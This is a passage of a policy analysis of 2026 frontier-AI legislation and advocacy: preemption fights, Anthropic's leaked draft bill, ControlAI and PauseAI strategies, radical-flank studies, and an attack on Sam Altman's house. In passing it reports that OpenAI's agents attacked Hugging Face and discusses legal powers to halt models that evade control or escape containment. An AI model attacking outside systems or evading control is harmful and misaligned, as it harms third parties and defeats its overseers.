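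Even so, he judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. He thought most of the bill's safety-minded opponents would support it or become neutral if its sponsors made clear that it would override only state rules on frontier transparency, incident reporting and audits, and replace them with strong federal versions.

### The FRONTIER Act of July

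Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Like the June draft, the bill would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But according to Hashim, it explicitly exempts child-safety laws and covers state laws that seek to govern frontier AI, whereas the draft covered those that seek to govern the development of any AI model.

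The change won over some critics, at least partly. ARI had opposed the June draft, but it titled its July response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The narrower clause addressed the danger to child-safety laws but not Bullock's worry about the future. While preemption lasted, California could not have widened SB 53's definition of an incident to cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which had become public a week earlier.

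Narrowing the clause also caused political problems. Some senior Republicans had considered even the June version too narrow, Transformer reported, and House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections. Jung, of the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise whatever the White House did.

### The coalition's minimum terms

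The 16 September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI published, set out minimum terms for a federal law. Twenty organisations and five individuals signed it, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies as well as groups that work on existential risk. The signatories wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, more examination of models before companies use them internally, and a strong federal minimum that leaves states free to add rules. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

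The coalition's demand about state laws goes further than Bullock's position. Bullock would give up some state laws in return for robust federal replacements, while the coalition would keep states' power to exceed any federal standard, however strong. Bullock's trade looks safer if the federal regulator can raise its standards over time, but the coalition's approach also protects people against a regulator that has that power and doesn't use it.

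### Anthropic's leaked draft

In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed circulating the draft and said it represented the company's own policy framework, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

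The 37-page draft was unfinished, with blanks for some penalties and time limits. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes how it would work:

1. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

2. The largest developers would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents, and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days.

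3. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

4. Commerce could ask a single federal court in Washington to suspend the model, at first for 45 days.

5. States would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation of AI developers. They would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI.

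The compute threshold was a tenth of California's, so the draft would cover more models, which is a point in its favour. Hashim also thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research, but much weaker overall.

His first objection was that evaluators could certify themselves. FRONTIER set requirements for evaluators, but Anthropic's draft didn't license them or set standards for them. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the results. That condition stops a company from paying for a particular result, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time. Bullock predicted, in a post Hashim quotes, that auditors would offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

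This part of the draft also seems to contradict the framework it was meant to translate. In that framework, which Amodei published in June, governments and industry would set standards for independent evaluators.

Blocking a model would be hard. Commerce would have to show a court that there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Judges can be a useful check on officials, but here they would have to decide every question about a new technology "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators who had tested it.

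The court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that nothing required the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Suppose a suspension would cost $500 million, while leaving the model running carried a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, 20 times the cost of the suspension. A sensible judge might weigh that damage anyway, but might also decide that a 1% chance was not an imminent risk.

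Calvin's most serious charge was that Anthropic's draft bill would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model. Unlike FRONTIER, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. When California sued OpenAI in November, for example, it asked for an injunction under state nuisance and unfair competition laws. Under the draft, OpenAI could have argued that a state court had no power to grant an injunction that halted a model.

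The charge that a compromise law prevents stronger rules is weaker for the federal government, which would keep its export controls and other national security powers. Those powers were enough to take Fable 5 off the market in June.

Finally, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. States would lose their own powers over these subjects, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year. He added that the summer's incidents had made stronger laws easier to pass than they were when Trahan and Obernolte wrote their first draft.

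### Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics. Cimino said some congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's framework might look like as a bill. He added that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas, such as pacing, were too new for the company to have drafted them as legislation.

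He defended preemption in principle, provided it is narrow and Congress passes a very strong federal standard in return. He pointed out that federal law already overrides state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Some members of Congress were also very reluctant to pass an AI law that put no limits on state or federal regulation. But he promised to revise the draft to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

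Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared the proposed procedure to emergency action against dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power, and he invited further discussion. He said the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

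Mowshowitz was not persuaded, arguing that an ordinary workplace hazard is a poor comparison because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He noted that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order before the employer has been told. He wanted officials to be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it in court afterwards. He also pointed out that the government might know little about what was happening inside a company beyond what an evaluator chosen by that company reported.

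Both sides can cite the Fable 5 order. Officials had removed Anthropic's product with little warning, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz also thought the government had handled the case terribly. He proposed giving it a formal power to act at once, followed by a quick court challenge. This would give a company some protection without leaving a dangerous model running during the court case.

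He thought the draft showed that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. That may judge Anthropic's motives too harshly. On 7 December, Amodei said that he hadn't read the text, his team had gone beyond its task, and the preemption language was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said the company's position on regulation had not changed and promised to join the lobbying personally. His account makes it less likely that he planned a weak bill, but it also means that Anthropic sent Congress a proposal on catastrophic risk before its chief executive had checked it.

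### Bills without preemption

The three frontier AI bills before Congress in early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would all let states keep stronger laws. This meets one of the coalition's main demands, but the revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Dropping preemption removes the biggest risk that a modest federal law will block stronger state ones. It also removes the concession that brought Obernolte to the negotiations with Trahan. If Cimino is right about Congress's reluctance, these bills may be harder to pass than the compromise they replaced. Until one passes, states can keep strengthening their own laws, but the federal government will have to rely on powers like those it used against Fable 5 to stop a dangerous model.

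## Should safety advocates ask for what can pass or for what they think is needed?

Some of the people who signed the September letter asking Senate leaders for standards and audits would rather ban superintelligence. Others who share their fears think this kind of compromise has wasted years, because politicians who hear only about audits never learn that the person asking for them expects AI to kill everyone.

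An advocate has to decide what to say about the danger, what law to ask for and how to campaign for it. These choices are largely independent. Someone can tell a senator that AI will probably end humanity and still ask only for an audit bill, or ask for a total ban in a polite meeting.

### Moderates, radicals and their audiences

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris divides people who fear AI catastrophe into radicals and moderates, based on how they spend their time. Radicals, such as PauseAI and MIRI, campaign for costly restrictions on AI development. Moderates look for cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt, and try to get the companies to spend slightly more on safety. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers himself a moderate.

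Radicals often say that moderates become too friendly to AI companies because they work with the companies' staff. Shlegeris agrees, but he thinks moderate work has the big advantage of an audience that knows the subject. Company staff notice when he bluffs about AI and think less of him for it, and when they reject an argument, they can tell him which part is weak. He expects these conversations to change his mind, and he doesn't have to sound more confident than he is.

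A radical mostly talks to politicians and the public, who know less about AI and have little time for it, so a striking message works better than a careful one. To Shlegeris, people who work on radical policy change often seem sloppy and disconnected from reality. He also thinks they are easier to fool. They rarely see whether anyone acts on their advice, so a politician can claim to agree with them and do nothing.

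He doesn't conclude that moderates have the better strategy. He is excited about many radical projects, and he thinks that working inside an AI company carries substantial risks to clear thinking.

An expert audience also won't correct mistakes it shares. Engineers at an AI lab will quickly catch a false claim about how the lab trains its models, but they are less likely to notice when an argument is too generous to the lab, since most of them have already decided it's a good place to work.

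Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that moderates come to believe whatever sounds moderate. He cited two forecasts from the circle around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One gave 2050 as the median date for human-level general AI, and the other put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Progress since then has made 2050 look much too late. The 5% estimate is harder to judge, because a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. He also misdescribed one of the assumptions behind that estimate, and accepted a correction.

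Another commenter pointed out that moderate beliefs and moderate strategies are different things. Shlegeris himself describes the AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world", which is not a moderate belief. A PauseAI volunteer objected that the picture of careless activists didn't match his experience. One of the group's recent campaigns was about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and a campaign like that has to get the details right.

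### Soares's case for candour

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argues that people, especially those who work in policy, should say what they actually believe about AI, loudly and often. He thinks listeners pick up on the speaker's attitude and will treat the idea that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. They are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat.

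Soares's test is whether speakers plainly name the danger as they see it. Someone who says "this is your most likely cause of death" passes if they believe it, while someone who talks only about terrorists and bioweapons but privately worries about superintelligence fails. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official where the boldest claim other guests would make was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that recursive self-improvement and superintelligence were much bigger worries and could wipe people out, perhaps starting within three years.

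His main evidence is the reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. That is impressive for a book with such a blunt title. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. Praising a book is also much easier than voting for what its authors want.

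Soares disagreed with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for rules strong enough to prevent it. The friend thought the veto proved this advice wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have passed.

Soares drew a different lesson. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had said AI regulation would put the United States behind China, and that JD Vance had said it would entrench the big technology companies. He concluded that politicians saw an ordinary dispute about an industry and hadn't grasped that the bill's supporters feared extinction. He thought the bill itself encouraged this mistake, because a request for annual reports looked "fishy" coming from people who believed everyone was going to die.

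Soares concedes that the veto fits both readings. Later events favour the friend's view of what California would pass, because the weaker SB 53 became law a year after the veto. Cruz and Vance had no say over a California bill anyway. Soares also understates SB 1047, which asked for much more than reports. But he wanted a law that would prevent extinction, and SB 53 falls far short of that.

He objects mainly to hiding one's reasons, and much less to making small requests. He suggests politely giving a senator your honest view and then working together wherever your interests overlap. MIRI's assessment of the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill took roughly this approach. Candour makes things harder for the sponsors of modest bills, because opponents can quote the sponsors' larger fears as proof that they really want a ban.

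Some replies to Soares were about tone. One commenter agreed that people should speak without embarrassment but didn't believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence. That commenter preferred to say, just as plainly, that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener finds it strange, since the listener may feel insulted or decide the speaker is an ideologue. Soares agreed that it helps to consider what the other person already believes.

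Soares and Yudkowsky met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. His bill to ban superintelligence came seven months later. It is the kind of result Soares hoped for, though Sanders had long campaigned against powerful corporations and the bill also followed the attack on Hugging Face.

### Alfour's charge of avoidance

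Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, accuses the AI safety community of spending a decade finding clever reasons to do anything except tell politicians and the public about extinction, superintelligence and the policies needed to prevent them. He calls this pattern "the Spectre" and blames it on unease about sounding extreme, a community that rewards over-clever plans, the desire to build advanced AI, and personal ties to AI companies. As a result, he says, the warning reached most people ten years late.

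Alfour thinks lobbying has four steps: getting a politician's attention, informing them, persuading them, and giving them something to do. Most AI policy organisations act as if persuasion were the hard part, so they worry about respectability. He says persuasion is the easiest part, because politicians don't want to die and most have never heard about the danger. Before ControlAI started briefing politicians, he says, experts told it that politicians couldn't hear about extinction and that it should stick to current issues.

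ControlAI had itself campaigned on current issues, including deepfakes, in a series of short campaigns meant to get funding going. A critic called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it misled people.

Part of his case is moral and doesn't depend on results. He thinks it is dishonest for people who believe in extinction risk to work in AI policy without making that belief abundantly clear. This seems too strict for someone with a narrow job, such as drafting whistleblower rules, but it's a fair standard for someone whose job is to tell politicians what the biggest risks are.

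### What ControlAI's briefings achieved

ControlAI began contacting British politicians in December 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026), a favourable assessment, reports that 125 of them had signed its statement by 5 May 2026. About three staff did most of this work, starting with no parliamentary contacts. Among politicians who didn't already support the campaign, almost half signed after a meeting.

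The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited politicians at or near the fastest rate. Both writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The table uses their figures for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns, and the yearly rates are calculated from those figures.

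| Campaign | Length | Politicians signed | Per year | MPs signed | MPs per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 16 months | 125 | 94 | About 46 | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 5.5 years | 246 | 45 | 192 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 12 months | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 3.5 years | 412 | 118 | 412 | 118 |

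ControlAI looks fast if you count everyone who signed, but among members of the House of Commons, where governments win or lose votes on laws, it was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. The rest of its supporters sit in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In fairness to ControlAI, few politicians had heard of superintelligence before anyone lobbied them, whereas most had already heard of climate change and the European Union.

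When the total stood at 112, a critic replied to Alfour, doubting that signatures meant much. The critic counted 35 of the 650 MPs among the signatories, picked five of them at random and searched for their statements on AI. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about matters such as deepfakes and data centres. In February, 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion about the harms of chatbots that doesn't mention extinction, so perhaps a few dozen MPs will sign most things critical of AI. PauseAI UK also reports that 63 politicians signed an open letter it wrote.

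Alfour answered that he was refuting the specific prediction that politicians couldn't hear about extinction and superintelligence. The signatures refute that prediction, but they don't support his larger claim that ControlAI's approach works better than alternatives such as funding model evaluations or government testing institutes. Another critic argued that a politician needs only a little information to sign a vague statement, but has to share the advocates' view of the world before voting for a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

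The statement's wording makes it even weaker evidence that advocates should ask for a ban. It attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives, so a signatory doesn't have to endorse it directly. It does say that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but its only request is for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the government had already promised and any supporter of compulsory audits could endorse. ControlAI had combined frank language with a moderate request, so its success is better evidence for candour than for strict demands.

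ControlAI's requests have since become stricter. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) describes how the group began to argue for a prohibition once politicians understood the issue better. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement.

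This is much better evidence than the original statement, because the signatories supported a particular bill with a demanding aim. But they signed after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the briefings may not fully explain their support. The government also said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help.

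ControlAI's choice of audience may explain the gap between its signatures and its influence. It mostly briefs backbenchers and peers, while the AI industry concentrates on ministers, who decide what the government will do. The assessment by lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

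The group is now trying the same approach abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, and that its work had led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

ControlAI lobbies politicians mostly in private meetings, while PauseAI and others also want a mass movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht advised people who fear AI catastrophe against building one, even though he thought the public was already on their side.

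His first objection is that a movement needs a fixed demand, and good AI policy keeps changing. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union could unite people with very different motives because the goal stayed the same for years. A movement that had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a limit of 10^25 operations, would now be demanding something unworkable. Its leaders would find it hard to change course, because members often see a new goal as a betrayal. They also couldn't point to results, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits.

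Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Technical arguments about loss of control won't draw large crowds to protests, so organisers will recruit people who are angry about jobs, data centres or big corporations. Those people may be right to be angry, but they will want different laws.

The movement could also damage support that already exists. Leicht credits real public opposition with helping to defeat the 2025 plan to penalise states that regulate AI. If safety funders had organised the people who called their senators, the senators could have dismissed them as a paid campaign. And once protesters do something foolish, opponents will blame every group that works on AI safety, especially if the same donors fund them. Leicht would rather support narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as Encode, which identifies as a youth group and has worked on laws against sexual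 abuse material.

Organisers answer that politicians will respond to public anger whether or not safety advocates help to direct it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI, and that whichever constituencies take part will shape the law. If people worried about extinction stay away, McCoy expects Congress to leave their concerns out. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, call movement-building a badly neglected way to help governments keep people safe.

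PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions, its organising director Felix de Simone told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. This guards against a takeover of the movement by keeping its demand fixed, but it gives up the flexibility Leicht wants. It should suit people who think a pause is the right policy whatever happens next, but trouble people who expect to revise their views.

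Sanders's politics centre on the power of billionaires, so his record partly tests Leicht's fear. His data centre moratorium fits the prediction, but his ban on superintelligence suggests that the populist cause hasn't displaced his concern about extinction.

The protest movement was still small in the spring of 2026. A March protest at Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which started with a small group. That campaign took 20 years to get its first ban, and few people who fear superintelligence think they have that long.

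### Do radicals help moderates?

The radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's radical wing has on support for its moderate wing. It could be positive, if radicals make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames moderates for what radicals do. No one seems to have published an experiment that tests it on AI campaigns, so the nearest evidence comes from other movements.

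*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Each participant read about two groups. The researchers separately varied whether the first group's demands and tactics were moderate or radical. The second group was always the same moderate one.

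The climate experiment varied the first group's demands and tactics. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group. The figures for demands are simple averages of the published results.

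| Change in the first group | Support for the moderates, animal rights | Support for the moderates, climate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From moderate to radical tactics | 5.01 to 5.25 | 69.3 to 73.2 |
| From moderate to radical demands | 5.11 to 5.15 | 71.0 to 71.5 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderates in both experiments, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no measurable effect on support for the moderates, but they reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, they cut support for that group from 4.46 to 2.53, a bigger drop than radical tactics caused.

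Most campaigners for a pause or a ban combine radical demands with lawful tactics. Based on these results, they would not affect public support for moderates, but would lose some popularity themselves. That loss might be smaller for AI, because the radical groups in the experiments wanted people to stop eating meat or give up their cars, whereas superintelligence is not something people already have.

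The experiments also do not test bargaining, where a company may accept audits to avoid a ban, whatever the public thinks of moderates. Simpson and colleagues warn that their design makes a positive effect more likely, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. In real politics, opponents can try to get the public to associate the two groups with each other.

In November 2022 the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the blockade for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund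 pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the result.

A rise of 3.3 points in about two weeks is notable, but the protest may not have caused it, because the whole country was exposed to other events at the same time. A United Nations climate summit that month might have raised support for environmental groups without any protest. Ostarek and colleagues linked the change to people becoming more aware of Just Stop Oil, which makes the protest a likelier cause but doesn't rule out others, since people who follow the news closely would have heard more about both the protest and the summit.

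The largest of these experiments found that extreme protests didn't raise support for a more moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered test on 8,001 French citizens, who read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the protest, the bigger the drop.

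Other results are mixed. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that a radical wing increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people and reduced support for the radicals in an American one with 455. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), two further studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, found that disruptive protests turned people against the activists but didn't measurably reduce support for climate action.

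The studies are a poor basis for planning a campaign around the radical flank effect. Any gain for moderates is small, and the French results suggest that extreme tactics can harm the cause more than they help it. Leicht adds that moderates benefit only if the public clearly distinguishes them from the radicals, which is difficult when the two groups share donors and friends.

### Threats and violence

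In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a manifesto that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server over about two years. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to him.

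PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It doesn't allow members to do anything illegal, and posting in an open chat forum doesn't mean that someone acts for the group that runs it. But Leicht had warned about this kind of connection seven months earlier, and reports of the attack named PauseAI because of it.

Moderate organisations had already begun to distance themselves from heated language. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

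Both sides of the argument about movements could cite the attack as a new example. People who already distrusted mass campaigns could say that telling the public it is about to die will push someone to violence. Transformer suggested nearly the opposite, that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a movement that gave frightened people something lawful to do. It argued that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without the wave of attacks on oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably made people violent.

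One attack isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations. The climate comparison is reassuring about warnings in general, but Yudkowsky and Soares tell people that everyone may die soon and that a handful of companies are responsible, a more urgent message than most climate campaigners have used. This message is a reason for them to condemn violence often and give their followers peaceful things to do, but it isn't a good reason to hide what they believe.

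Many people outside the AI safety world cheered the attack online. This suggests that anger at AI executives extends well beyond people who fear extinction, though comments on Reddit and Instagram are a poor sample of the public. Legislators did not visibly turn against AI safety afterwards. Illinois enacted its audit law in July, and the proposals in Washington and London to ban superintelligence followed in September. The attack may still have reduced support for the movement, but there seems to be no before-and-after survey like the one on Just Stop Oil.

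## Are moderate bills a cover for stopping AI?

Soares complains that people who fear extinction from AI ask for modest laws and keep quiet about their reasons. Many opponents of those laws have also noticed the mismatch between the fear and the requests, and they conclude that the laws are a cover for stopping AI.

Critics accuse existential-risk advocates of using mild-looking bills to disguise their aim of halting AI. They also accuse leading AI companies of spreading fear to win rules that burden their rivals, which would be a form of regulatory capture.

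People often combine the charge that a moderate bill is meant to stop AI with the charge that it is meant to enrich Anthropic, although the two predict opposite results. A bill that halted AI would ruin Anthropic, so a bill that protected its business would have to let AI development continue. A coalition could still include people with each motive. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for the customers. But one bill can't have both effects, so a critic who makes both charges against it should say which effect to expect.

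Good evidence of a hidden agenda would be a power to stop AI that the bill's stated purpose doesn't require, a refusal to give up that power in negotiations, or sponsors who say one thing in public and another in private. Good evidence of regulatory capture would be costs that fall mainly on a company's rivals, fears that the company voiced only when it had something to gain, or lobbying by the company for stricter rules for others than for itself.

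### Reason's case against SB 1047

In 2024, the libertarian magazine Reason made the hidden-agenda charge against SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* argued that state senator Scott Wiener and his co-authors had "hidden their authoritarianism in this vague and arbitrary language". It predicted that the bill would deter companies from developing new models, "which is perhaps the point". Effective altruism, the movement named in the title, tries to do as much good as possible per dollar, and its donors have paid for much of the work on extinction risk.

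The article's best evidence was the bill's wording. Variations of "reasonable" appeared more than 30 times, and the article said a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would decide what the word meant. It predicted that the division would hire people who shared the drafters' fears and would block research it disliked.

Reason also said that developers would have to prove in advance that their models could never cause critical damage. But as Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model at the time. The harm it addressed was a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage.

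The complaint that SB 1047 was vague was fairer, and legislators acted on it. In August 2024 they removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. Anyone hoping to stifle the industry through a friendly regulator would have been giving up their main tool by removing the division.

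Reason compared SB 1047 with the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill drafted by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy. That bill was drastic. Its administrator could have shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority and, during an emergency declared by the president, seized and destroyed hardware. A ratchet clause would have made its rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen.

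The draft shows that some people in the movement wanted the government to have enormous powers over AI. They set out those powers publicly, where anyone could object, and no member of Congress had agreed to sponsor the bill. Reason called SB 1047's wording "deceptively milder". If a drastic bill proves extremism and a mild bill proves deceit, no wording could count in an author's favour.

### What the sponsors and funders wanted

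Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* named the billionaires Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz and the multimillionaire Jaan Tallinn as financial backers of an AI safety movement that had pushed to pause AI research. It also noted that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, one of SB 1047's sponsors.

The article is partly right, since Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter in favor of a pause. But Open Philanthropy is a poor example of a group secretly campaigning for a halt, because Yudkowsky attacks people associated with it for being too relaxed about the danger. The article treats donors who disagree with one another as one movement with one goal.

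The Center for AI Safety had made its fears public a year before the bill's final votes, when it published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Wiener and two of the other sponsors, Teri Olle of Economic Security California and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. That may have been true of all three, but Soares's account suggests that at least some of the drafters chose to say less about extinction than they could have. This supports a weaker version of the charge, that supporters played down how frightened they were. It doesn't show that they concealed what the bill would do, since anyone could read the bill.

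Supporters have also promoted a bill about catastrophes on a misleading basis, to give voters a more familiar reason to support it. When opponents targeted Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member behind the RAISE Act, an advocacy group called the Tech Oversight Project (2025) said his bill would protect people from dangerous chatbots that were "already claiming young people's lives". But a chatbot that encouraged one teenager to commit suicide would have fallen far below the threshold of harm in the version then awaiting the governor's signature.

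The concessions in the later bills are hard to reconcile with a plan to stop AI. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made developers' risk assessments of internal models confidential. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those causing actual harm, which probably explains why California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. In New York, TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports, Bores said that talks with large AI companies led him to drop outside audits, which the industry refused to accept.

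A patient campaigner might accept a bill as moderate as SB 53 just to get some law passed, and then ask for more. This slippery-slope argument can be right even if nobody is hiding their aims. But it isn't evidence of what SB 53 itself does to AI companies, and legislators would have to vote again to pass anything stricter.

The critics' strongest evidence is from September 2026, when the lead lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws publicly called for the labs to agree on a common pace. These lawmakers now want AI development to be slower. But they said so openly, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the statement is weak evidence of what they wanted in 2024 or 2025. People change their minds about this subject. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, publicly opposed SB 1047, and two years later he was planning a ban on self-improving AI.

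### When a backer's motives matter

Suppose someone who wants AI stopped supports a law requiring yearly audits. They would support it whether it was a secret first step towards a ban or only made AI companies slightly more careful, so their support is almost no evidence of which kind of law it is. Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute signed the same letter asking for audits in September 2026, and an audit clause would have the same effect whichever of them proposed it.

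Motives matter more when a law leaves important decisions to somebody. The table applies this to rules in the California laws and federal bills.

| Rule | What the text settles | Who decides the rest | Whose motives matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53's incident reports | The deadline and the types of incident | Mostly nobody | Hardly anyone's |
| SB 53's safety frameworks | Ten topics to cover | Each company | The company's |
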